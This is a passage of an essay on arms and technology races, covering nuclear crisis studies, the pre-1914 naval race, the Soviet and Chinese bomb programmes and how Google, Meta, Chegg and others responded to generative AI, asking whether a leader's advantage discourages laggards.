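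In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argues that nuclear superiority helps states win crises because it shifts the balance of resolve in their favour. Across 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional forces and for how states get into such crises. He reports only "some support" for the idea that political stakes influence the result. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, finds that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

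*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same month, found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. It examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state used a military threat to demand that another change its behaviour. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons are of little use for conquest, and that using them to punish an opponent would have severe consequences for the state that used them. The threatened state can therefore doubt that the other side cares enough about its demand to carry out the threat. Kroenig, by contrast, argues that a larger arsenal strengthens resolve.

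Both studies could be right, since they measure different things. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, and a state in his data can win by keeping what it has. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare having nuclear weapons with having none, and count only demands for change. A larger arsenal might help a state resist pressure without helping it extract concessions. Ruiz and Preble (2026) insist on this distinction in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, arguing that the two tasks require different weapons and a different degree of resolve.

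But Kroenig's result may not be reliable. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed his evidence in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the advantage of superiority disappears under other reasonable ways of classifying the crises and modelling the data. With only 52 pairings, a few disputed cases can change the result substantially. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) explains the disagreement differently, arguing that nuclear crises follow several different logics, so researchers who choose different cases should expect different answers.

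None of these studies finds that the less well-armed side generally has more at stake. If it did, and if stakes decided the outcome, inferior states should have won at least as often as superior ones. In Kroenig's data, superior states won more often, but his critics find no clear relationship between superiority and winning.

### Britain and Germany at sea

In the naval race before the First World War, Britain was the leader and had more to lose. It imported much of its food and had a small army, so an enemy that defeated the Royal Navy could have starved or invaded it. Germany relied mainly on its army for safety, and had managed without a large battle fleet until the turn of the century.

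Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, said in a speech in Glasgow on 9 February 1912 that the British navy was a necessity, while the German navy was "from some points of view" more "in the nature of a luxury". He said that naval power meant existence for Britain and expansion for Germany. Churchill was hardly impartial, since he was defending British naval spending while Germany prepared to enlarge its fleet again. The German press resented the word "luxury", and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German naval programme, regarded sea power as essential to his country's future as a great power.

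British and German shipbuilding gives Churchill's view some support. Germany ordered four large modern warships a year from 1908 to 1911. Britain feared losing its lead, so it ordered eight in 1909 alone. In March 1912, Churchill announced that Britain would keep a 60 per cent lead in such ships and would build two for every one that Germany added to its existing plans. Germany added three battleships to its plans that year but spread them out, and it ordered only two large warships in 1912 and three in 1913. By early 1913, Tirpitz was prepared to accept a ratio of sixteen British ships to ten German ones. Germany put its money into a very large expansion of the army instead.

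The Anglo-German naval race resembles the contest in which only the leader faces a penalty for losing. In that contest, the leader tries harder and the laggard eases off. The race isn't a clean test, because Germany's 1908 navy law had already scheduled a drop to two ships a year from 1912. British determination and the cost of the army can explain why Tirpitz failed to restore the faster pace, but not why the law included the slower one.

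Germany slowed its battleship building because its leaders feared a war against France and Russia together and thought soldiers would protect them better. A state can believe its survival is in danger and still consider a particular race nonessential. A government that fears American or Chinese domination might similarly decide to spend more on nuclear weapons than on AI.

### What wars and victories reveal about stakes

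The record of wars and crises can suggest that the weaker side usually cares more even when it doesn't. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that states enter crises, or back out of them, according to both their interests and their military strength. Those still involved when a crisis escalates are therefore likely to have a similar combination of the two. A weak state still involved at that point probably cares a great deal about the dispute, because otherwise it would have backed down.

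A historian who studied only wars could conclude that weak states usually have more at stake than strong ones, even if they don't. Suppose there are a hundred disputes between a strong state and a weak one, and each side has a high stake in half of them, independently of the other. Strong states always stand firm, but weak states fight only when their stake is high, so fifty disputes lead to war and the weak state gives way in the other fifty. The weak state has a high stake in all fifty wars, but the strong state has a high stake in only about twenty-five.

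Evidence of resolve also needs to be separate from the result. If the evidence that North Vietnam was more determined is that it won, no war could disprove the claim that the more determined side wins. Mack largely avoids this problem by inferring stakes from who can invade whom, which an observer can know before the fighting starts. Britain's dependence on imported food was also clear before anyone ordered a battleship. Private records made before the outcome was known are better evidence than public declarations, because leaders benefit from sounding determined.

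In AI, too, spending alone doesn't show how much a government fears losing. A government that doubles its AI budget after falling behind may fear subjugation, but it may also expect large profits or have found a cheaper source of chips. One that holds its budget steady may be unafraid or unable to buy more chips. Being behind also doesn't show that a government has more to lose than the leader, so researchers have to find out what each would lose if defeated.

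## Did the American nuclear lead discourage the Soviet Union and China?

The nuclear arms race is a useful test because historians have records of what some leaders of the trailing countries said in private. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only nuclear power for the next four years. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. The American lead was not enough to make either poorer rival give up. The Soviet Union built its bomb in a country ruined by war, and China kept working on its own through a famine.

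### How Hiroshima changed the Soviet project

Soviet leaders knew that an atomic bomb might be possible long before they gave it priority. David Holloway, the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a spy sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 with evidence that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Joseph Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, but its head, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, struggled to recruit people during the war. Holloway estimates that the project had about a thousand people, maybe fewer, in early 1945.

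In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 6 August the United States bombed Hiroshima, and two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that made building the bomb the state's highest priority. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the European part of the country. Even so, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project by 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. The Manhattan Project had employed about 130,000 at its peak.

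*Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records a January 1946 meeting about the bomb at which Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. Stalin added that even after so much suffering, the state could afford to let several thousand people live very well, with their own cars and country houses.

The end of the war in Europe freed people and factories, but it can't fully explain the sudden expansion, since Kurchatov and Beria had asked for so little in May. Stalin also knew about the American project before August. His spies had reported that the Americans would test a bomb in July, though they expected an explosion only about a quarter as large as the real one. Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked, that it was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected and that the United States would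 use it. This made being without a bomb look more dangerous and a Soviet project look more likely to succeed. Both were reasons to try harder, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

The hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb, helps to show whether the Soviet Union was responding to evidence that a weapon would work or to the danger of being without it. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists concluded that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible and recommended going ahead. Beria, who was busy with the first atomic test, did nothing until five months after that test succeeded in August. On 31 January 1950, President Harry Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within a month. Beria warned Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and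 expensive, but argued that the Soviet Union needed one because its enemy would have one. Soviet physicists learned little from Truman's announcement about whether the bomb would work, so Beria was probably responding mainly to the danger of being without it.

### What Stalin was afraid of

Stalin did not think an American attack was imminent. Holloway says Stalin saw the United States demobilising and expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. His immediate worry was that the Americans would use the bomb to get their way in negotiations. Three officials with him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 later remembered him saying something to that effect. He tried to look unimpressed and told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

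The penalty Stalin feared in the 1940s was therefore years of American pressure, perhaps followed by a war he was not ready for. This did not threaten the Soviet Union's survival in the short run, but it was enough to justify an enormous effort to catch up. A government may refuse to accept second-class status even if it does not expect to be conquered.

### Copying the bomb and finding the uranium

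The Soviet Union could learn from the American program. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. He also revealed a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have discovered because they had no plutonium to study. Kurchatov and his chief designer copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

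Fuchs could not supply uranium, however, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where to get enough. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, tried to secure the world's supply for the West, and in December he claimed that the United States controlled 90 per cent of it. But Soviet scientists had already found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which saved them about a year on their first reactor. In 1946, prospectors found large deposits in Soviet-occupied Germany.

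Groves was trying to impose the kind of resource limit that makes a loser penalty ineffective in an all-pay auction. He failed because uranium was more common than he thought and Stalin was willing to pay for a search. Kurchatov originally promised a Soviet bomb in 1947. The first test didn't take place until August 1949, but Americans were still shocked that it had happened so soon.

### Why China wanted a bomb

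In January 1955, the Chinese leader Mao Zedong was considering a nuclear weapons programme. The day before the decisive meeting, Premier Zhou Enlai told two scientists about the nuclear threats that China believed the United States had made against it. Zhou's list, which the historian Zuoyue Wang gives in *Theory Attached to Practice* (2018), began with the Korean War and included several episodes from 1954. One followed China's shelling of Jinmen, an island near the Chinese coast held by the rival Nationalist government in Taiwan. Another came after China sentenced thirteen captured American airmen as spies.

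These threats were probably not the only reason for the decision. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), the head of the Communist Party's secret service began recruiting nuclear and rocket scientists soon after August 1946. In early 1950, Stalin showed Mao a film of the Soviet test and hinted that Soviet weapons would protect China too, but Mao came away more determined that China should have its own. By January 1955, Chinese geologists had found uranium, and the Soviet Union was about to offer help with nuclear energy. China therefore had a stronger motive and a better chance of success at the same time, much as the Soviet Union did after Hiroshima.

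Burr and Richelson write in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) that Mao knew China would struggle to neutralise American nuclear strength but believed that even a few weapons would raise its international prestige.

### Soviet help and the famine

Nikita Khrushchev, who became Soviet leader after Stalin died, tried in 1954 to persuade Mao that China did not need its own bomb because it had Soviet protection. But he also needed Mao's support against rivals in Moscow. He first offered help with peaceful nuclear research, and in 1957, after Mao backed him in a leadership crisis, he promised a sample bomb. Shen and Xia argue that he changed his mind after China shelled Jinmen again in 1958 without consulting him, which made him think Mao was too belligerent to trust with nuclear weapons. In June 1959 he withheld the sample, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers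 had left.

Many Chinese projects stalled without Soviet equipment and designs. Shen and Xia conclude that this slowed the programme considerably but did not weaken Mao's determination and may have strengthened it. The Chinese named their first bomb 596, after the year and month Khrushchev broke his promise.

The advisers left during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise quickly, and that killed tens of millions of people. In the summer of 1961, senior officials argued about whether to suspend the nuclear programme, which competed for money with conventional weapons and the rest of the economy. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, wanted to continue, and he won. Foreign Minister Chen Yi also supported it. In 1963 he told Japanese reporters that economic trouble and the quarrel with Moscow had caused serious delays, but that China would go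 on "at the risk of losing our pants", as Time's *Red China* reported.

Lewis and Xue (1988) estimate in *China Builds the Bomb* that China's nuclear weapons programme cost about 10.7 billion yuan between 1955 and 1964, slightly more than the country's official defence budgets for 1957 and 1958 combined. Spread over ten years, that is about a fifth of the defence budget each year. This was a lot for a poor country, but a government willing to go without other weapons could afford it.

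The decision to continue in 1961, during a famine, suggests that Chinese leaders valued the bomb highly, though perhaps not as highly as the total cost implies. They had already paid for much of the work, so they only had to decide whether a bomb was worth the cost of finishing it. They also had less personal reason to stop because they were not starving themselves.

### Fear, prestige and ambition

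A state may build nuclear weapons for the sake of its standing, even if it does not fear for its survival. Britain and France built bombs under American protection, partly to remain great powers. The Soviet Union also cared about its standing. During most of the 1950s it seems to have had only about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States, but after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 its leaders decided to catch up. Holloway attributes this decision to their belief that the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals, rather than to a need to destroy particular targets.

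Officials may also promote a weapons programme because it brings them power. Beria took control of the Soviet project in late 1944 and liked to expand his responsibilities, but ambition alone doesn't explain why he asked for so little in May 1945 and received so much in August. In China, the bomb gave scientists some protection from political campaigns against intellectuals, and Nie was defending his own department when he argued against suspension. Such interests may help explain why the Chinese programme survived the famine, but not why Mao started it.

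Fear of American pressure best explains the timing of the Soviet nuclear effort. The Chinese decision is harder to interpret, because Mao wanted independence from Moscow as well as protection from Washington. There is little sign that the American lead itself made either country's leaders less willing to pursue nuclear weapons.

### Why the United States did not attack

The leader could have tried to stop the laggard by force. In the late 1940s, some Americans favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. But the United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army might have responded by overrunning western Europe. NSC-68, a secret American strategy paper of 1950, rejected a preventive war partly because it probably would not make the Soviet government surrender. A later Russian study that Holloway describes similarly concluded that even the thousand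 or so bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war.

China was a more tempting target. John F. Kennedy, president from January 1961, thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the decade. Burr and Richelson show that his government considered air strikes, sabotage and a raid by commandos from Taiwan. In July 1963, Kennedy sent an envoy to ask whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said a China with nuclear weapons would be more restrained.

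Robert Johnson, a State Department official, made the case against attacking China's nuclear facilities. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American weapons could reach China while Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. The following year he estimated that destroying the known facilities would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt them underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let the Chinese nuclear test go ahead rather than attack without provocation.

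The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives Robert Johnson's work a lot of credit. Burr and Richelson say more cautiously that State Department analysts may have helped discourage an attack. President Johnson also wanted to avoid a wider war in Vietnam, and he was campaigning as the peace candidate.

American intelligence might not have been good enough for a successful attack anyway. Analysts expected China to use plutonium, so they focused on a suspected reactor at Baotou. But the first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson thought was unfinished and might never work. The plant had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January 1964, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left it intact.

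### What second place was worth

In the contests described earlier, the laggard gains nothing from its effort unless it wins. Nuclear weapons were different because they protected a country even if a rival had built them first. In a 1963 study quoted by the National Security Archive, the State Department recognised the "direct military value" of a bomb to China as a deterrent against attack.

Suppose that facing a nuclear rival without a bomb does a state 100 units of harm, and that having its own bomb reduces the harm to 20. A programme costs the equivalent of 30 units and has an 80 per cent chance of producing a bomb. The state then expects to lose 66 units with the programme, instead of 100 without it. The size of the rival's lead doesn't affect the calculation, because a bomb built ten years after the rival's still reduces the harm from then on.

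If only the first bomb had any value, and the state had a 5 per cent chance of building it, the same programme would reduce the expected harm by 4 and still cost 30, so the state should give up. The Soviet Union and China were never in that position, so their persistence doesn't show that a laggard will keep going when only the winner benefits.

The risk of a preventive attack can make the programme not worth pursuing. If an attack would destroy the programme and cause another 60 units of harm, the programme is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is below about 27 per cent. Unlike domination by a nuclear rival, a preventive attack is a penalty that a state can avoid by giving up its programme.

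Having a few bombs did not make a state completely safe. China had been testing nuclear weapons for nearly five years when the Soviet Union threatened its nuclear forces in August 1969, during fighting on their border. Burr and Richelson say it is unclear whether the Soviet Union really meant to attack.

### Threatened states that gave up or failed

The Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs are famous because they succeeded. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons. At least ten others considered it or started and then stopped, and some of those had at least as much to fear as Mao did.

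The Chinese test horrified Chiang Kai-shek, who led the Nationalist government in Taiwan and believed Taiwan was China's main target. He asked the United States to attack Chinese nuclear facilities, and Taiwan later began a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States forced Taiwan to cut the programme back in the 1970s and to close its main reactor in 1988. South Korea started a programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It gave up plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to reconsider the whole alliance.

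Iraq and Libya had no such ally. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, which ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and international inspectors dismantled what remained. Libya bought equipment from a Pakistani smuggling network but made little technical progress. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up the programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, but in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him.

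In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer a theory that fits many of these cases. They argue that a state builds a bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably deals with, and if its enemies think a preventive war would do them too much harm. Enemies think this when the state is strong or a powerful ally protects it. A weak state without allies may therefore be the least likely to finish a bomb, despite having the most reason to want one.

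The Soviet Union was protected by a huge army, and China by a huge population and, at first, a Soviet alliance. Even after the alliance broke down, American military chiefs thought that attacking China's nuclear facilities without Soviet cooperation might lead to escalation. Iraq had no comparable protection. The United States protected Taiwan and South Korea, but it could threaten to stop if they continued their nuclear weapons programs. Losing their ally was a penalty both could avoid, and it probably looked worse to them than having no bomb.

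None of these four states stopped simply because a rival was too far ahead. South Korea's main enemy, North Korea, didn't have a bomb at the time. These cases therefore provide little evidence on whether a lead discourages a state that is behind. They show that fear of a rival is often not enough to keep a programme going when an enemy can attack it or an ally can punish the state for continuing.

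### What would have to be true of AI

The Soviet and Chinese cases are a good guide to an AI race only if a powerful AI would protect a state even when a rival had built one first. It might, if the laggard could use its AI to defend its computer networks and keep its weapons working. But if the first state could use its own AI to disable the laggard's systems or prevent the laggard from finishing them, second place would be worth much less. The laggard's incentives would then be closer to those in a contest with one winner, where a large lead can discourage the competitor who is behind.

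The laggard would also have to survive until it finished its project. Chinese scientists needed almost ten years to build a bomb, and their facilities were deep inside a country that the United States did not want to fight. A laggard in AI might be less exposed to attack than China was if it already had nuclear weapons, but sabotaging a data centre might be easier to hide than an air raid on Baotou, which would make an attack more likely.

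Copying might be easier in AI than it was for Kurchatov, since a thief who stole a finished model's files would have the model itself, whereas Fuchs could provide only a description of a bomb. The laggard would still need enough computing power to run the model. The Soviet government found plenty of uranium once it looked for it, but advanced chips have to be manufactured.

The copy would also need to stay useful. A bomb based on the 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949, however many better bombs the Americans had built since. A stolen AI model might be far less useful after four years if the leader had used its own models to develop much stronger ones.

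## How did companies respond when generative AI threatened their main business?

Unlike the Soviet and Chinese governments, a company that fears ruin cannot force citizens to bear the burden of its response. When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, many companies realized at about the same time that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, might replace what they sold. Some had billions of dollars to spend on a response, while others had almost nothing.

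### Does an established company have more reason to innovate than a newcomer?

Economists call a company that already dominates a market the incumbent and a newcomer the entrant. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a company can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. This difference is the stake described earlier. Economists have long disagreed about how much an incumbent would earn if it didn't invest.

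Suppose an incumbent earns 90 a year, and a new product would raise this to 100. If an entrant introduced the product instead, competition would push prices down, leaving the incumbent with 40 and the entrant with 30.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist may invest too little in innovation because a new product takes sales from its old one, which economists call the replacement effect. For example, if a new product would earn a profit of 30 and replace an old one that earns 20, an entrant with no old product would gain 30 by introducing it. The monopolist would gain only 10, provided nobody else was going to introduce it.

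Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in 1982 by assuming that the entrant will get the new product if the incumbent doesn't. The incumbent then earns 100 with the patent and 40 without it, so the patent is worth 60 to the incumbent and still only 30 to the entrant. If the two bid for it, the incumbent wins by offering slightly more than 30. *R&D investments and the persistence of monopoly* (2005) summarises the argument as saying that a monopolist has more to lose from letting a competitor in than the competitor has to gain. This is because competition reduces the two companies' combined profits, in this case from 100 to 70. If the incumbent loses, its profit falls from 90 to 40, a loser penalty of 50, while the entrant faces no penalty.

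Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that nobody can be sure who will succeed, or when. If the entrant has only a 20 per cent chance of introducing the product, an incumbent that does nothing can expect 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 90 = 80. The product is then worth 20 to the incumbent, less than it is worth to the entrant. In this example, the incumbent has more at stake than the entrant only if the entrant's chance is above 40 per cent.

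The incumbent's advantage disappears if the new product would make the old one worthless, so that the winner earns 100 and the loser nothing. The entrant's stake is then 100, while the incumbent's stake is 55 if the entrant has an even chance of success and reaches 100 only if the entrant is certain to succeed. Consistent with this, *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) credits Reinganum with showing that the motive to pre-empt an entrant is strongest when the innovation is not so drastic.

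A successful rival product can therefore make an incumbent try harder by convincing it that somebody will replace its business anyway. Etro argues in *Innovation by Leaders* that the replacement effect vanishes if anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to a research budget in advance. Outsiders keep entering until another project would be unprofitable. If the incumbent does more research, fewer outsiders enter, so its old product becomes obsolete at about the same rate whatever it does, and holding back would not protect its profits.

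Incumbents can also buy technology they fail to invent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that an entrant that won the patent could sell it to the incumbent, who values it more. If such sales are possible, entrants that are better at research always win the race. Similarly, a company that cannot build a leading AI model can usually pay to use someone else's.

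### Entry near the frontier and far behind it

The best evidence on how threatened companies behave comes from British manufacturing. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, studied what happened when foreign companies opened new factories in Britain between 1987 and 1993. In their theory, newcomers with the latest technology constantly threaten to drive existing companies out of business. Companies close to the technological frontier respond by innovating more, because that can help them survive. Those far behind have less reason to innovate, because they expect to lose anyway.

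Aghion and colleagues followed 5,161 British-owned establishments in 180 industries. They measured each industry's distance from the frontier by comparing its productivity with that of the same industry in the United States. Foreign companies may choose where to build based on the strength of local competition, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used changes in entry that followed government reforms, such as the European single market and Margaret Thatcher's privatisations.

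An increase in foreign entry equal to half a per cent of an industry's employment raised later annual productivity growth by 2 percentage points in industries close to the frontier and by 0.7 points in the middle of the range, but reduced it by 0.6 points in industries far behind. These effects are large compared with average growth of 1.1 per cent. Patents showed a similar pattern in a separate sample of 174 companies, which suggests that companies near the frontier were inventing things as well as copying the newcomers. Entry by new British companies had no such effect, probably because few of them had technology good enough to threaten existing companies.

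The threat was hard to avoid in both kinds of industry, so the difference supports the idea that an unavoidable penalty encourages only competitors who still have a chance. But the study measured how far whole industries were behind their American equivalents, so it doesn't show how a weak company responds when the leader is in the same industry. The results were stronger, though, among companies likely to be leaders at home.

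### Google

Google was close to the frontier when ChatGPT appeared. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, and it had a chatbot, LaMDA, that only a limited number of people could try. In December 2022, executives told staff that wrong answers would harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot also had no obvious place for the adverts that Google sells beside its search results. Caution and the replacement effect both gave Google reason to wait, as long as nobody else released a popular chatbot.

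That month, according to the New York Times, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved staff to AI products. On 6 February 2023 it announced a chatbot called Bard, and two days later its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after people noticed a factual error in a promotional video. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis. The new laboratory released its first Gemini models in December 2023. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries above ordinary search results to everyone in the United States, and one of these summaries recommended glue as a pizza ingredient.

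Google also bought what it lacked, as Salant's argument would suggest. In August 2024, it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from the start-up Character.AI and to rehire its co-founder Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who had left Google in 2021.

By late 2025 Google had caught up. In *Q4 earnings call*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the release of Gemini 3 that November a major milestone and reported that search revenue had grown 17 per cent. Two weeks after Gemini 3's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own. The Gemini app had a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That month Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 replaced it in November.

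Google's search business has survived so far, but it may still be vulnerable. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that search revenue growth slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 per cent in the third, and that some investors feared AI was taking business from search. Part of the pressure comes from Google's own AI Mode, which answers searches like a chatbot and, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026), earns less per query than ordinary search. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave these lower earnings as one reason for the slowdown, along with exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending. He also said that most AI Mode queries are ones people would not otherwise have made.

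### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had less to fear from chatbots, because people don't go to Instagram mainly for answers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, worried instead about depending on other companies' technology. In 2021 Apple changed the privacy rules on iPhones, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue the following year. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, presents Meta's AI spending as an attempt to own the whole system this time. Wallace adds that Meta's new AI agents, which are meant to shop for people, could disrupt the advertising business that funds them.

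In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, which disappointed many developers and left the company clearly behind. Meta responded by spending much more. In June it put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence laboratory. According to Fortune (2025), Meta also recruited aggressively with multi-million-dollar job offers and committed to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, mainly on data centres and other infrastructure.

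Zuckerberg had not yet seen the new laboratory's models when he approved much of the money. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an interview with him and Wang, he recalled preparing at the end of 2025 to write a cheque for $100 billion or $200 billion and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Meta released the resulting model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026. The company had gone from a disappointing laggard to the frontier in about eighteen months. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that the model's arrival ended any hope that the leading companies could agree to slow down, because Zuckerberg wants to go faster.

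### The risk of spending too little

Executives at Google and Meta have said that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting. Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of spending too little was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*).

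The explanations that came with these statements were milder than the statements themselves, which sound like fear of ruin. Zuckerberg described a company that prepares for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three, and so misses the most valuable new products. This is more a missed prize than a loser penalty. Part of Pichai's argument was that too much capacity would do little harm, since Google could use spare data centres for its other services.

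Trying and failing could also be expensive. According to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026), Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta could have avoided any such loss by not making the bet.

The table shows both companies' capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment, in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from their annual results, and those for 2026 are the forecasts they gave in October.

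| Year | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 32 |
| 2023 | 32 | 28 |
| 2024 | 53 | 39 |
| 2025 | 91 | 72 |
| 2026 | 195–205 | 135–145 |

Other technology companies have increased their spending too. An analyst cited by Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* estimates that the sector's capital spending will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

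Even the richest companies now spend more cash than their businesses generate. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending was 121 per cent of the cash from its operations (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It covered the difference partly by selling shares and borrowing, and had already raised $84.8 billion from investors in June. Meta was planning to sell $95 billion of shares. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) says the new shares will carry no votes, so that Zuckerberg keeps control.

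Investors' patience therefore helps to limit how much these companies can spend. When Zuckerberg promised in July 2025 to spend hundreds of billions on data centres, Meta's share price jumped. Keegan, in *Zuckerberg: Meta is building “several multi-GW clusters”*, took this as a sign that investors saw spending too little as the main risk. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10 per cent after its October 2026 results, although slower search growth was probably as much to blame as the spending.

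### Companies with less to spend

Chegg sold American students answers to homework questions for a monthly fee, and ChatGPT could answer many of the same questions for free. Chegg quickly announced, in April 2023, that it would build a tutor called CheggMate with OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Two weeks later its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers, and the share price fell by almost half in a day.

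CheggMate did not stop Chegg's decline. Revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to about half that in 2025, and the company cut staff repeatedly, including 45 per cent of its remaining employees in October 2025. Google, meanwhile, had introduced AI summaries to defend its own main business, and Chegg sued it in February 2025, arguing that the summaries were keeping students from visiting Chegg's site.

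Chegg could not have responded as Meta did. The $14.3 billion that Meta invested in Scale AI was roughly Chegg's entire market value at its peak in 2021. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending every day and a half exceeded Chegg's revenue for all of 2023. But Chegg's troubles began before AI. Demand for online study help had dropped after the pandemic, and Chegg's shares had lost more than four-fifths of their value before Rosensweig's warning.

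Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had a similar problem. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs found that activity on the site fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. They measured the fall relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers, announced AI features of its own and, in October 2023, laid off 28 per cent of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to supply its archive of questions and answers to Google and OpenAI.

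Stack Overflow had content that AI companies wanted, so it could make deals with them as well as compete. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, also licensed its pictures to OpenAI for training, and in January 2025 it agreed to merge with its rival Getty Images. Chegg was in a weaker position because AI companies didn't need to buy anything from it for their models to answer its customers' questions.

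Larger companies became frightened in early 2026. On 3 February, after Anthropic released tools that let its Claude models do legal and other office work, shares in Thomson Reuters fell by about 16 per cent and those in LegalZoom by about 20 per cent. Investors also sold shares in many companies that sell business software by subscription, fearing that customers would use AI agents instead or write their own programs. These falls measure investors' fear rather than the companies' effort, and most of the companies were still growing.

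Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, shows that lack of money isn't the only reason to stay out of the race to build the best models. In February 2026 it announced plans to buy back up to $50 billion of its own shares, more than Alphabet's capital spending in either 2022 or 2023. It offered customers AI agents, but these relied heavily on other companies' models. Its managers may have thought the threat was exaggerated, or that their customers and data would protect them better than a model of their own. Fear of AI can lead a company to spend on something other than frontier AI, just as Germany's fears before 1914 led it to add soldiers instead of battleships.

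### Fear or opportunity?

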